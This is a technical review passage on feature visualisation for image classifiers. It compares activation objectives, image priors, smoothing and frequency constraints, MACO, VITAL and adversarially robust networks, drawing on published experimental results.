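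Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, note that researchers often choose the step size and the noise separately, which biases the sampler but speeds up training. Nguyen and colleagues defend the separate weights because they found that these gave a better balance between quality and variety. Their best model, which adjusts a generator's code instead of pixels, uses the weights (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷). The code values average about 10, so noise of around 10⁻¹⁷ disappears in rounding when it is added to them. Nguyen and colleagues call the process sampling, but with so little noise it is much closer to optimisation.

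### Raw activation, softmax or log softmax

The probabilistic update needs the gradient of log p(y|x), and a classifier's p(y|x) is its softmax output. Write l_j for the raw activation of class j, c for the chosen class, and s_j = exp(l_j)/Σ exp(l_k) for the softmax probability. A researcher can then follow any of these gradients:

| What the search maximises | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Raw activation, l_c | ∂l_c/∂x |
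| Softmax, s_c | s_c · (∂l_c/∂x − Σ s_j · ∂l_j/∂x) |
| Log softmax, log s_c | ∂l_c/∂x − Σ s_j · ∂l_j/∂x |

The last two differ only by the factor s_c. In a network with 1,000 classes, the chosen class may start with a probability near 0.001, which makes the softmax gradient about a thousand times smaller than the log softmax gradient. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this small initial gradient, rather than the influence of the other classes, explains why earlier researchers got poor images from the softmax. They recommend log softmax, which fits the derivation and worked well in their experiments.

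Taking the logarithm doesn't stop the search from pushing down the other classes, which is what Simonyan and colleagues had blamed. Without a prior, it doesn't change which image is best, because log s_c is highest exactly where s_c is. *Feature Visualization* also reports trying a logarithmic form of the objective, which worked no better than the plain probabilities. Its best pictures came from raw activations, but it adds that a strong generative prior fixes the problem with probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues used such a prior, so the two reports may not conflict.

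Raw activation has a different weakness. An image that maximises the "hartebeest" neuron is likely to excite the "impala" neuron too, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Log softmax subtracts what the classes share, so the image has to show what distinguishes a hartebeest. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to see everything that drives the neuron or only what distinguishes its class from the others.

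Raw activations may also contain a hidden prior. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that one can read a classifier's activations as an unnormalised joint density, p(x, y) ∝ exp(l_y). Adding up the classes gives p(x) ∝ Σ exp(l_j), and dividing the first by the second gives back the softmax. On this reading

l_c = log p(y = c|x) + log p(x) + constant

so maximising the raw activation already includes a p(x) of the network's own. L2 decay then multiplies in a second prior. Log softmax removes the first, leaving only the prior that the researcher chose.

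Ordinary training doesn't determine this built-in p(x). *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function g(x) to every last-layer activation leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, if a linear classifier has l_j = w_j·x and we add v·x to every l_j, where v is a picture of a teapot, its predictions stay the same. But the best image for class c under an L2 penalty changes from w_c/(2λ) to (w_c + v)/(2λ), so a teapot appears in the visualisation of every class.

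Real networks don't produce such arbitrary pictures, and Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training happens to bring the built-in density close to the real one. To test the link between density and gradients, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that improves the match. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, although accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. Reducing the match had the opposite effect on the gradients. These results support the link, but the claim about ordinary training remains a conjecture.

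The objection applies mainly to the last layer, since adding g(x) to a middle layer would usually change what later layers compute. For a middle layer, p(y|x) is itself artificial, because Nguyen and colleagues take a softmax across neurons that were not trained to give probabilities.

### The peak and a typical sample

Samples from the Gaussian that L2 decay assumes look like television static rather than natural images, because each colour value is an independent random number. The most probable single image is x = 0, a nearly uniform grey.

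These two pictures are very far apart. The squared length of a sample is the sum of d independent squares, each averaging σ², so the sample's length is close to σ√d. For a 227 by 227 colour image, √d is about 393, and almost every sample has a length between 390σ and 396σ. The density at zero is e^(d/2), or about e^77,000, times the density at that distance, but so few images lie near zero that samples almost never land there.

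A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, explains the paradox with 100 trials that each succeed with probability 0.8. The most probable sequence is 100 successes, which is about 10¹² times as probable as any particular sequence with 80 successes. But there are more than 10²⁰ sequences with 80 successes and only one with 100, so the number of successes is almost always near 80.

Including the neuron doesn't close the gap. For a linear neuron with a(x) = w·x, treat exp(a(x)) as an unnormalised p(y|x). Multiplying it by the Gaussian prior gives

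exp(w·x − ‖x‖²/(2σ²)) ∝ exp(−‖x − σ²w‖²/(2σ²))

which is another Gaussian, centred on σ²w. This centre is the image that L2 decay finds, w/(2λ) in the earlier notation. A sample is the same pattern plus static of standard deviation σ. Suppose the neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 5 across images drawn from the prior, which means that σ‖w‖ = 5. The pattern then has length 5σ and the static about 393σ, so a person would see only static. The neuron would still respond strongly, at 25 give or take 5, because most of the static cancels in the weighted sum. Correct sampling under this prior therefore produces a fooling image.

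L2 decay is useful because it leaves out the noise. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that, in general, gradient ascent without noise finds the peaks of a density, and adding noise turns it into sampling. With a Gaussian prior and a linear neuron, the peak is also the average of the samples, so leaving out the noise loses nothing about the pattern.

With range clipping, every pixel with a non-zero weight is at b or −b at the peak. But if the weights are small compared with 1/b, the average of many samples is close to b²w/3, which keeps the relative sizes of the weights. The saturation therefore comes from looking for the peak, not from the uniform prior itself.

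Better priors also have a gap between their most probable images and their typical samples. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) steered diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, towards images with a higher density than ordinary sampling produces. They often got cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures. Maximising an image's probability is therefore not a reliable way to make it realistic, even when the density is learned from photographs.

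### Neighbouring pixels and the 1/f spectrum

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. Under an isotropic Gaussian they are independent, but a Gaussian with a covariance matrix Σ in place of the single variance σ² can describe correlations between them. Its log density is −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, and the best image for a linear neuron changes from σ²w to Σw.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the neuron had weight 1 on the low-frequency part of the image and 3 on the high-frequency part, and no L2 penalty could change that 3 to 1 ratio. Now suppose the low-frequency part has variance 100 and the high-frequency part has variance 1. Equivalently, each pixel has variance 50.5 and the two pixels have a correlation of 0.98.

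| Prior | Best image (low, high) | Stronger part |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian, variance 50.5 | (50.5, 151.5) | High, 3 to 1 |
| Correlated Gaussian, variances 100 and 1 | (100, 3) | Low, about 33 to 1 |

Both rows use the same neuron and the same pixel variances. Only the correlation differs, but the two pixels of the best image change from having opposite signs to being nearly equal, at about 73 and 69.

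The correlated Gaussian amounts to a separate rate of decay for each frequency. With ε1 = ε2 = 0.1, the high-frequency part loses 10% of its value at each step and the low-frequency part loses 0.1%. If both start from zero, the high-frequency part is larger for about the first 28 steps, and the low-frequency part takes about 700 steps to get halfway to 100. If the search stops early, the noise that the prior should suppress may still dominate.

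The ratio of 100 to 1 is realistic. Averaged over many photographs, the amplitude at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f, so the variance falls as 1/f², and a tenfold increase in frequency reduces the variance to about a hundredth. Frequencies in a 227-pixel image run from one cycle to about 113 cycles across the image, and the variance falls by a factor of more than 12,000 over that range, whereas an isotropic Gaussian gives every frequency the same variance.

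This regularity makes the better Gaussian easy to compute with. A full covariance matrix for 154,587 values would have about 24 billion entries. But the Fourier transform splits an image into frequencies, and *Feature Visualization* explains in a note that these are uncorrelated with one another if the correlation between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. The prior then needs only a variance for each frequency, plus the correlations between the colours.

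It might also reverse the bias that Yosinski and colleagues proposed, in which a neuron gives faint high-frequency signals 17 times the weight of strong low-frequency ones. If the low-frequency parts of photographs had 17 times the amplitude of the high-frequency parts, their variance would be 289 times as large. Multiplying the weights by the variances would then make the low-frequency part of the best image 17 times as strong as the high-frequency part, as in the photographs. This calculation assumes a linear neuron whose weights exactly compensate for the amplitudes.

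Even a Gaussian with the right spectrum does not model objects. Its samples look like clouds, with large soft patches and no outlines. The outlines in a photograph depend on phase, the position of each wave, because an edge forms only where waves of many frequencies line up. Scrambling the phases of a photograph destroys its objects but leaves its probability under this Gaussian unchanged. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a related method that fixes the strength of each frequency and optimises only the phases, and states that this keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. However, a photograph with scrambled phases would satisfy the same constraint.

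## What do smoothing and frequency constraints add?

Unlike limits on pixel values, smoothing compares neighbouring pixels. A frequency constraint goes further by setting how much coarse and fine detail the image contains. Neither needs a trained model of images. Used together, they often produce recognisable pictures, though usually with repeated parts and no overall layout.

### Total variation

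Total variation measures how much adjacent pixels differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the penalty

R(x) = (1 / (N · V^β)) · Σ [(x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²]^(β/2)

where the sum runs over every pixel and colour, N is the number of pixels and V is the typical size of a difference. A uniform image costs nothing however bright it is, so they combine this penalty with a limit on pixel values.

The exponent β determines how strongly the penalty discourages sharp edges. With β = 1, a jump of 10 between two pixels adds as much to the penalty as a ramp of ten steps of 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, because a sharp change around a tiny area has a short boundary and so adds little to the penalty. They settled on β = 2, which penalises the jump ten times as much as the ramp. This removes the spikes but blurs the edges. A β below 1 fits real photographs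 better, but it makes the spikes worse.

In the earlier two-pixel example, an L2 penalty left the high-frequency part three times as strong as the low-frequency part. An added term, μ(p₁ − p₂)², penalises only the high-frequency part. With μ = 10λ, the low-frequency part of the best image becomes seven times as strong as the high-frequency part.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, applied total variation as a separate operation after each gradient step, running 100 iterations of a second algorithm to find a smoother image close to the current one. Judging by eye, they got fairly good pictures of AlexNet's class neurons with total variation alone.

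### Blurring the image

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. *Feature Visualization* describes it as an L2 penalty that grows with frequency. A blur one pixel wide keeps about 95% of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels, but only about 1% of stripes that alternate every pixel. If a linear neuron's gradient adds both patterns equally at every step, the broad wave eventually becomes about 20 times as strong as the stripes.

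In *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) equate blurring the image after every step with penalising squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which is total variation with β = 2. The two match closely when the blur is narrow.

Both rules also weaken real edges, because sharp outlines contain high frequencies. A bilateral filter reduces this damage by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour. Nguyen and colleagues instead started with a wide blur and narrowed it during the search, so that large shapes formed before sharp detail. Combined with random shifts of the image, this worked as well as total variation.

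### Jitter, rotation and scaling

Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each gradient step. The search then maximises the average response over all the shifts:

x* = arg max [E_τ a(shift(x, τ)) − R(x)]

Here τ is the random shift and E_τ is the average over it. Drawing a new shift at each step approximates this average, so it isn't computed exactly.

For a linear neuron, averaging over shifts is equivalent to averaging shifted copies of its weights. The two-pixel neuron has weights (2.83, −1.41). If a one-pixel shift swaps the two positions, the average of the original and shifted weights is (0.71, 0.71), which has no high-frequency part. Broad patterns remain because a small shift hardly changes them.

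Unlike blur, which softens everything, jitter keeps fine detail that a deep network can respond to at many positions. It mainly removes patterns that depend on exact alignment with the grid the network uses to downsample the image. This fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that jitter gave larger and crisper structures.

Rotation and scaling work in a similar way. Rotating the image by 5 degrees moves a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, and scaling the image by 5% moves that pixel by 5. Neither moves the centre, so researchers usually add jitter as well. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

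Strictly speaking, these transformations are not a prior p(x), because their effect depends on the target network. An image that activates this network's chosen neuron at every angle is not penalised, even if it resembles nothing found in photographs.

The evidence on how much jitter helps is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement when they added jitter to total variation, and Baust and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they combined jitter and a multi-scale search with their filters. These comparisons rely on visual judgement and use different networks and settings.

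### Changing the coordinates of the search

Blurring the gradient instead of the image looks like a small change:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε2 · G(∂a/∂x(t))

where G is the blur. But when a researcher blurs the image at every step, a contribution from 100 steps ago has gone through about 100 blurs. Here it has gone through only one. High frequencies therefore grow more slowly, but nothing removes them once they have formed, and a gradient that keeps pushing for them will eventually produce them.

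*Feature Visualization* explains this as a change of coordinates, known as preconditioning. Suppose the search adjusts numbers z, from which a fixed matrix P produces the image, x = Pz. By the chain rule, a gradient step on z moves the image by

ε2 · P · Pᵀ · ∂a/∂x

If P multiplies one pattern by 10 and another by 1, the first grows 100 times as fast for the same gradient. As long as P is invertible, every image is still reachable and has the same activation as before, so the best images are the same. P changes only the path the search takes, which may affect which of several local peaks it reaches.

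Olah and his co-authors optimise the image in coordinates where the values for photographs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They adjust the image's Fourier components and multiply each by a factor that falls with frequency, following the 1/f spectrum of photographs. They also measure how the three colours vary together in the training set and use coordinates that remove the correlation. Most of this variation is in overall brightness, so brightness changes quickly during optimisation and unusual colour contrasts develop slowly.

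The two-pixel neuron shows how this differs from a penalty. Let P multiply the low-frequency part by 10 and the high-frequency part by 1. Starting from zero, the search produces the two parts in the ratio 100 to 3, the same as the best image under the correlated Gaussian prior. But if an L2 penalty on the pixels limits the image, the ratio ends up at 1 to 3, because the change of coordinates alters neither the penalty nor the neuron. An L2 penalty on z instead gives a final ratio of 100 to 3, because it penalises rare patterns more. The same coordinates can therefore either just speed up the search or act as a prior, depending on what limits the image and when the search stops.

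Olah and his co-authors could not tell which happens in practice. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search had not converged. Yet even without any other restrictions, the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. The linear example is consistent with both observations if the search stops early.

Baust and colleagues compared the approaches on a related task, reconstructing 1,000 photographs from a network's activations and classifying the results with a second network. For reconstructions from VGG19, the second network's accuracy was 44.0% with total variation, 43.5% with a filtered gradient and 13.8% with both the gradient and the image filtered. For reconstructions from DenseNet121, a deeper network, the figures were 5.9%, 4.5% and 10.4%. The heaviest smoothing gave the lowest accuracy for VGG19 but the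 highest for DenseNet121, so settings tuned on one architecture may not suit another.

### MACO: fixing the spectrum

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier coordinates stop working well on newer networks. They averaged the spectra of images optimised for a vision transformer's class neurons and found much more high-frequency energy than in photographs. They did not see this with older networks such as LeNet and VGG. Their method, MACO, therefore fixes the amount of each frequency.

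MACO sets each wave's magnitude r, which is its strength, to the average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases φ, the waves' positions:

φ* = arg max E_τ a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))), with r = average of |F(photograph)|

F is the Fourier transform. τ now takes a random crop, covering 25% of the image on average, and adds noise that changes each value by up to 0.1. The researchers optimised phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognise objects.

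Fixing the Fourier magnitudes leaves only the phases, which set how the waves line up, free to vary. It also fixes the L2 norm, which depends only on the magnitudes. If the image wraps round at its edges, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels is fixed too. An L2 penalty or a β = 2 smoothing penalty would therefore give every candidate image the same score.

Fixing the frequency magnitudes to those of photographs makes the image harder to interpret. For a linear neuron, the best phases are those of its weights, but the sizes of the weights no longer affect the image. If photographs have magnitudes of 10 and 1 in the low and high frequencies, the two-pixel neuron with weights 1 and 3 gives an image with parts 10 and 1. Weights of 1 and 300 would give the same image. If a neuron responds best to fine stripes on a blank background, the constraint also rules out that image.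 Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some features, including spurious ones, may require departing from the natural spectrum.

MACO is partway between a hand-written rule and a learned model. It uses the average magnitude at each frequency in real images, but it doesn't train a network or store any information about objects.

Fel and colleagues compared it with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 images and three scores. Plausibility is the distance between an image and photographs of the same class in the network's middle layers, so lower is better. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of a whole set of images with those of real ones, and lower is again better. Transferability is the accuracy of six other classifiers on the images, averaged here.

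| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

The improvement in transferability is large, but FID falls by only 2% to 8% relative to the Fourier method. Removing parts of MACO on FlexiViT shows that the fixed spectrum does not account for all of the gain. Without the crop and noise, MACO's FID rose from about 208 to 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its own transformations. MACO's plausibility score was still slightly better, at 707 compared with 736 for the Fourier method. Removing the crop and noise also raised MACO's activation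 from 5.05 to 11.7, so the less natural images excited the neuron more.

In one test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the one that would excite the neuron more. People who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than those who had seen Fourier images.

MACO also calculates a transparency mask by averaging the pixel gradients over the search. The mask hides regions that the neuron hardly influenced, which is useful because the fixed spectrum requires a certain amount of detail whether or not that detail increases the neuron's activation. The mask barely affected the scores and made no significant difference in the human test.

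### VITAL: matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in the target network's earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. For a class neuron, the real images are 50 random photographs of the class. For a neuron in a middle layer, they are the crops from training photographs that activate it most.

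For each channel, the algorithm sorts the activations across all positions in the new image and in each reference, then averages the references' sorted lists. It pulls the largest value in the new image towards the largest average value, the second largest towards the second, and so on. Suppose a channel that detects eyes gives 6, 5, 4 and 0 at four positions, and the references average 6, 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm leaves the 6 alone and pushes the 5 and the 4 down, which discourages extra eyes.

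Neurons in middle layers need another step, because their reference crops may share irrelevant content, such as grass behind a bird's beak. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the neuron under study. VITAL still uses small total-variation and L2 penalties and random jitter.

Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet50. They also included DeepInversion, an earlier method that uses feature statistics but also directly maximises the class activation. One of their scores comes from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text.

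| ResNet50 | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, target network | 21.30% | 29.43% | 100% | 99.90% | – |
| Correct class, CLIP | 6.73% | 12.87% | 29.90% | 66.62% | 69.11% |
| FID | 422.44 | 360.74 | 35.76 | 58.79 | – |

For the transformer ViT-L-32, CLIP recognised 55.97% of VITAL's images, 17.53% of MACO's and 10.30% of the Fourier images. The CLIP result is the most informative because CLIP played no part in making the images, whereas FID uses ResNet50 features, and VITAL optimises images to match such features.

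Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly 90 middle neurons responded to each synthetic image and to the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. VITAL's images excited the neurons slightly more than the photographs did. The Fourier and MACO images excited them less, which is a weak result for methods meant to maximise activation.

The VITAL paper also includes two studies with people. In one, 58 participants rated how well images matched a word or a set of reference crops, and described other images in their own words. VITAL's images received far more high ratings, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the correct class. In the other, 42 participants predicted which of two partly covered photographs would excite a neuron more. For middle-layer neurons, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with the Fourier method. For class neurons,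 VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%. The differences between methods were much smaller than in the ratings, and the second study covered only 13 neurons.

VITAL's main weakness is that the reference photographs supply much of the content. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references, CLIP's accuracy on the results fell from 66.62% to 47.30%, but the target network's accuracy was still 99.93%. The target network's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the images depict the class correctly.

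For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, VITAL without relevance scores produces an image of the whole mushroom. With relevance scores, the image shows mostly the cap and the colour of the spore print, which the class neuron seems to rely on. The image of the whole mushroom is easier to recognise but probably less informative about the neuron.

### What researchers use now

Recent work mostly combines these rules. Cowsik, He and Gromov (*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, 2025) used a typical mixture to study a network that sends different image patches through different modules. They search in Fourier and colour coordinates and pass the result through a sigmoid, a smooth function that replaces clipping by keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. At each step they shift the image by up to 6 pixels, rotate it by up to 10 degrees, scale it by up to 10%, and change its colours. They also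 add noise that fades to nothing over 2,048 steps, and penalise squared differences between neighbouring pixels.

The mixture doesn't guarantee an accurate picture. Cowsik and colleagues searched for images that would take the same route through the network as a given photograph. Of their three main examples, the network labelled the hummingbird correctly, but labelled the bell pepper a "spotlight" and the Welsh springer spaniel a "papillon".

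MACO is another common choice. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses it to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then checks whether the classifier gives the new image the same label. ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time, compared with only 11% for a vision transformer. The transformer's rate rose to 99% when the method visualised features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates mixed activations into more distinct features. Both transformer tests used MACO, so the low score came largely from visualising neurons instead of autoencoder features.

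### Repeated parts and missing layout

Total variation, blur and the magnitude spectrum don't depend on where things are in the picture, so moving an eye from a face to a corner hardly changes any of them. VITAL limits repetition by counting features, but it also doesn't track their positions within each layer. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL struggles with complex arrangements such as an ambulance.

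The neuron's gradient also contributes to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the gradient for "ostrich" strengthens the ostriches already in the image while drawing new fragments, and the search cannot separate the two effects. They tried two fixes on a version of AlexNet.

One method starts the optimisation from a blurry average of training photographs instead of noise. It sorts the photographs of a class into ten clusters by the network's own features, then averages the 15 nearest the centre of each cluster to make ten starting images. The results have more natural colours and a more coherent layout. Different starting images also reveal different things that excite the same neuron, such as a shop front and rows of produce for "grocery store".

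The starting image influences the result but does not fully determine it. The search often changed the number or size of the objects, and it produced a whole pepper when it started from stuffed or cut ones. Optimising for the "ostrich" neuron still produced ostriches when the search started from a cluster of other animals. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that classifiers learn the global structure of objects and not just isolated details. The redrawn objects support this, but a sensible background is weaker evidence because the general arrangement of colours came from the photographs.

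The other repair, centre-biased regularisation, came from the observation that very strong smoothing tends to give a single blurry object in the middle. The method started with strong smoothing on a 227 by 227 image, then enlarged the image twice while reducing the smoothing and the step size. During these stages the network received only regions near the centre. A short stage then sharpened only the middle, and a final stage allowed changes anywhere.

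The centre bias produced images with far fewer duplicates, although it does not guarantee a single object. For "milk can" it produced one can with no surrounding scene, and when optimisation also started from an average image, the can appeared on a table. Adding the bias to runs that started from an average image did not substantially improve the results, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs already have one object in the middle. The bias also makes the images less informative about number and position, since optimisation may still produce an image of one object for a neuron that responds more strongly to several.

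## When is a limit on the norm enough?

The rules so far restrict the search but don't change the network. The gradient comes from the network, so the noise may be due as much to the network as to the search. In 2019, researchers tested this by changing how they trained the network and putting almost no restrictions on the search.

They used adversarial training. For each training photograph, a search finds the small change that most increases the network's error, and the weights then adjust to classify the altered photograph correctly. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

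min_θ E [ max L(x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, a measure of the network's error. Researchers call the result a robust network.

### Single neurons without a regulariser

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks this way on ImageNet and on a simpler version with nine broad classes. They used ε = 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, moves each value by about two levels out of 255.

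They then maximised single neurons in the last layer before the classes, starting from noise or from random photographs, without a penalty, blur or jitter. The images showed recognisable features, and a given neuron produced the same feature from different starting points. The test photographs that excited the neuron most also contained that feature. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result often looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns. Jitter and rotation improved the images from another ordinary network, VGG16, but they remained much harder to recognise. They made all these comparisons by eye.

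The search limited each image to a distance of 1,000 from its starting point, which had no effect because two images with values between 0 and 1 are never more than 388 apart. In practice, only the number of steps, 200 of length 1, limited how far an image could move.

### Whole images inside a ball

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, optimised images for classes instead of single neurons. They minimised the loss for a chosen class y and, after each step, projected the image back to within a fixed L2 distance of its starting point x₀. The ball of allowed images is therefore centred on x₀, whereas the fixed-norm method centred it on the average image.

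They measured quality with the Inception score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The BigGAN in the table is a generator trained specifically to produce realistic images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Radius in adversarial training | 0.5 | 3 |
| Radius in the search | 30 | 40 |
| Steps | 60 of size 0.5 | 60 of size 1 |
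| Inception score, robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |
| Inception score, BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| Inception score, photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |

The robust classifier had a better Inception score than BigGAN on ImageNet, but its FID was much worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the classifier used to compute the Inception score is likely to be overconfident about their images, because the images are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other classifiers too.

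The starting images also helped. Each was a random sample from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of the chosen class, so it already had typical colours and a rough layout. The Gaussian is a small learned prior, and the limit on the norm keeps the result fairly close to the starting image. A distance of 40 on ImageNet averages about 26 levels out of 255 per value, which is enough to draw an animal but not to replace every colour. It is also 13 times the radius used in adversarial training, so that training affects the gradient even for changes much larger than those it covered.

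### Why the gradient looks more natural

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect geometrically. They assume that photographs lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. At any photograph, the gradient g splits into a part along the surface, g_on, and a part at right angles to it, g_off. Following g_on changes the picture in ways that photographs differ from one another, whereas following g_off adds something photographs don't contain, such as static.

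Suppose you add a little Gaussian noise u, with variance σ² in every direction. The network's output changes by about g·u, and the average square of that change is σ²‖g‖². If you remove the part of the noise that lies along the surface, the average square is σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. So if a network barely responds to small off-surface changes, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the surface, and the reverse is also true.

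In the two-pixel example, suppose photographs vary only in their low-frequency part. The neuron with weight 1 on that part and 3 on the high-frequency part has 90% of its squared gradient off the surface. Reducing the high-frequency weight to 0.1 lowers that share to about 1%.

Adversarial training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but it would likely reduce only the off-surface part because the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface can shrink without lowering accuracy. For example, if no training photograph has a high-frequency part, the weight of 3 has no effect on ordinary training and can stay at its starting value, but even a slight penalty on the gradient will shrink it towards zero.

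Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As they strengthened the robust training, the response to off-surface noise fell, while the response to noise along the surface at first stayed about the same. They also compared the networks' gradients with the score, the gradient of the log probability density, which they took from a diffusion model. The visual similarity between the two rose up to an intermediate level of robustness and then fell, so more robustness doesn't always give better images. Beyond that level, the networks also lost sensitivity along the surface, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

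They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training has this selective effect. The result above also covers only very small changes to a photograph, so it may not hold for a search that starts from noise.

### Starting from noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran such a search on 18 CIFAR-10 networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from uniform noise, followed the gradient of the log probability of a class, clipped every value to [0, 1] and usually stopped once confidence passed 90%. They compared the results with each network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

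An ordinary network and one with a robust accuracy of 43.21% produced only noise. A few classes, such as dog and horse, became recognisable at a robust accuracy of 60.04%, and horse, dog and deer were recognisable at 71.07%, but most images still looked like noise.

They also measured how varied the images for a class were, using the participation ratio:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance in direction j. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in a single direction, and d if they vary equally in d directions. It is about 10 for photographs of one class, about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for images from the ordinary network, and about 250 for images from the most robust networks. The recognisable images came from classes with ratios between 80 and 307.

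Part of the gap comes from the stopping rule. The search stops at 90% confidence, which an ordinary network reaches after such a small change that most of the starting noise remains, and uniform noise alone would score close to 3,072. The stopping rule doesn't explain the robust networks' failures. Where the ratio was lowest, the search moved about as far from its starting point as one random image is from another. It had therefore replaced most of the noise, but many of the results were still unrecognisable.

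These results are much less encouraging than those from 2019. The experiments differ in image size, the kind of change used in adversarial training and what they maximise, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Santurkar and her co-authors also started from images much closer to photographs, where the geometric explanation is most likely to hold.

Robust networks and people can classify even natural-looking images differently. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a search through the outputs of BigGAN for images that two robust classifiers confidently assign to different classes. Across 10,080 judgements, people classified the 1,008 images consistently, but individual networks agreed with them mostly at chance level. The test is deliberately harsh, since at most one of the two classifiers can be right about each image. Still,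 a recognisable image of a dog doesn't show that the network categorises dogs as people do.

Adversarial training also leaves some changes to raw activations unconstrained. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, on the grounds that its gradients, unlike an ordinary classifier's, resist arbitrary changes. This is true of the softmax's gradients but not of those of raw activations. Adding the earlier teapot to every raw activation leaves the softmax unchanged, even on altered photographs, so the adversarial loss stays the same. Santurkar and her co-authors avoided the problem by optimising the loss, which depends only on the softmax.

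### A robust network is a different network

Adversarial training changes the weights throughout the network and usually lowers its accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary one. With nine broad classes the gap was smaller (92.39% compared with 98.01%). The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images was 45% accurate.

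*MAGIC* (2022) reduces this drawback by training against smaller changes. The resulting "quasi-robust" classifier stays highly accurate and can still synthesise images, but it is a different network from the ordinary one.

The difference between the robust and ordinary networks matters if you want to understand one that is already in use. A neuron in the robust version may not detect the same thing as the neuron in the same position in the ordinary version, and Engstrom and his co-authors did not try to match them. They argue that their images depend only on the model, with no bias from a regulariser. That is true of the robust model, but they also describe adversarial training as a prior on the features that a network learns, so the prior now acts during training instead of during the search for an image. If the ordinary network relies on faint patterns invisible to people, adversarial training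 tends to remove that reliance, and images from the robust network won't show it.

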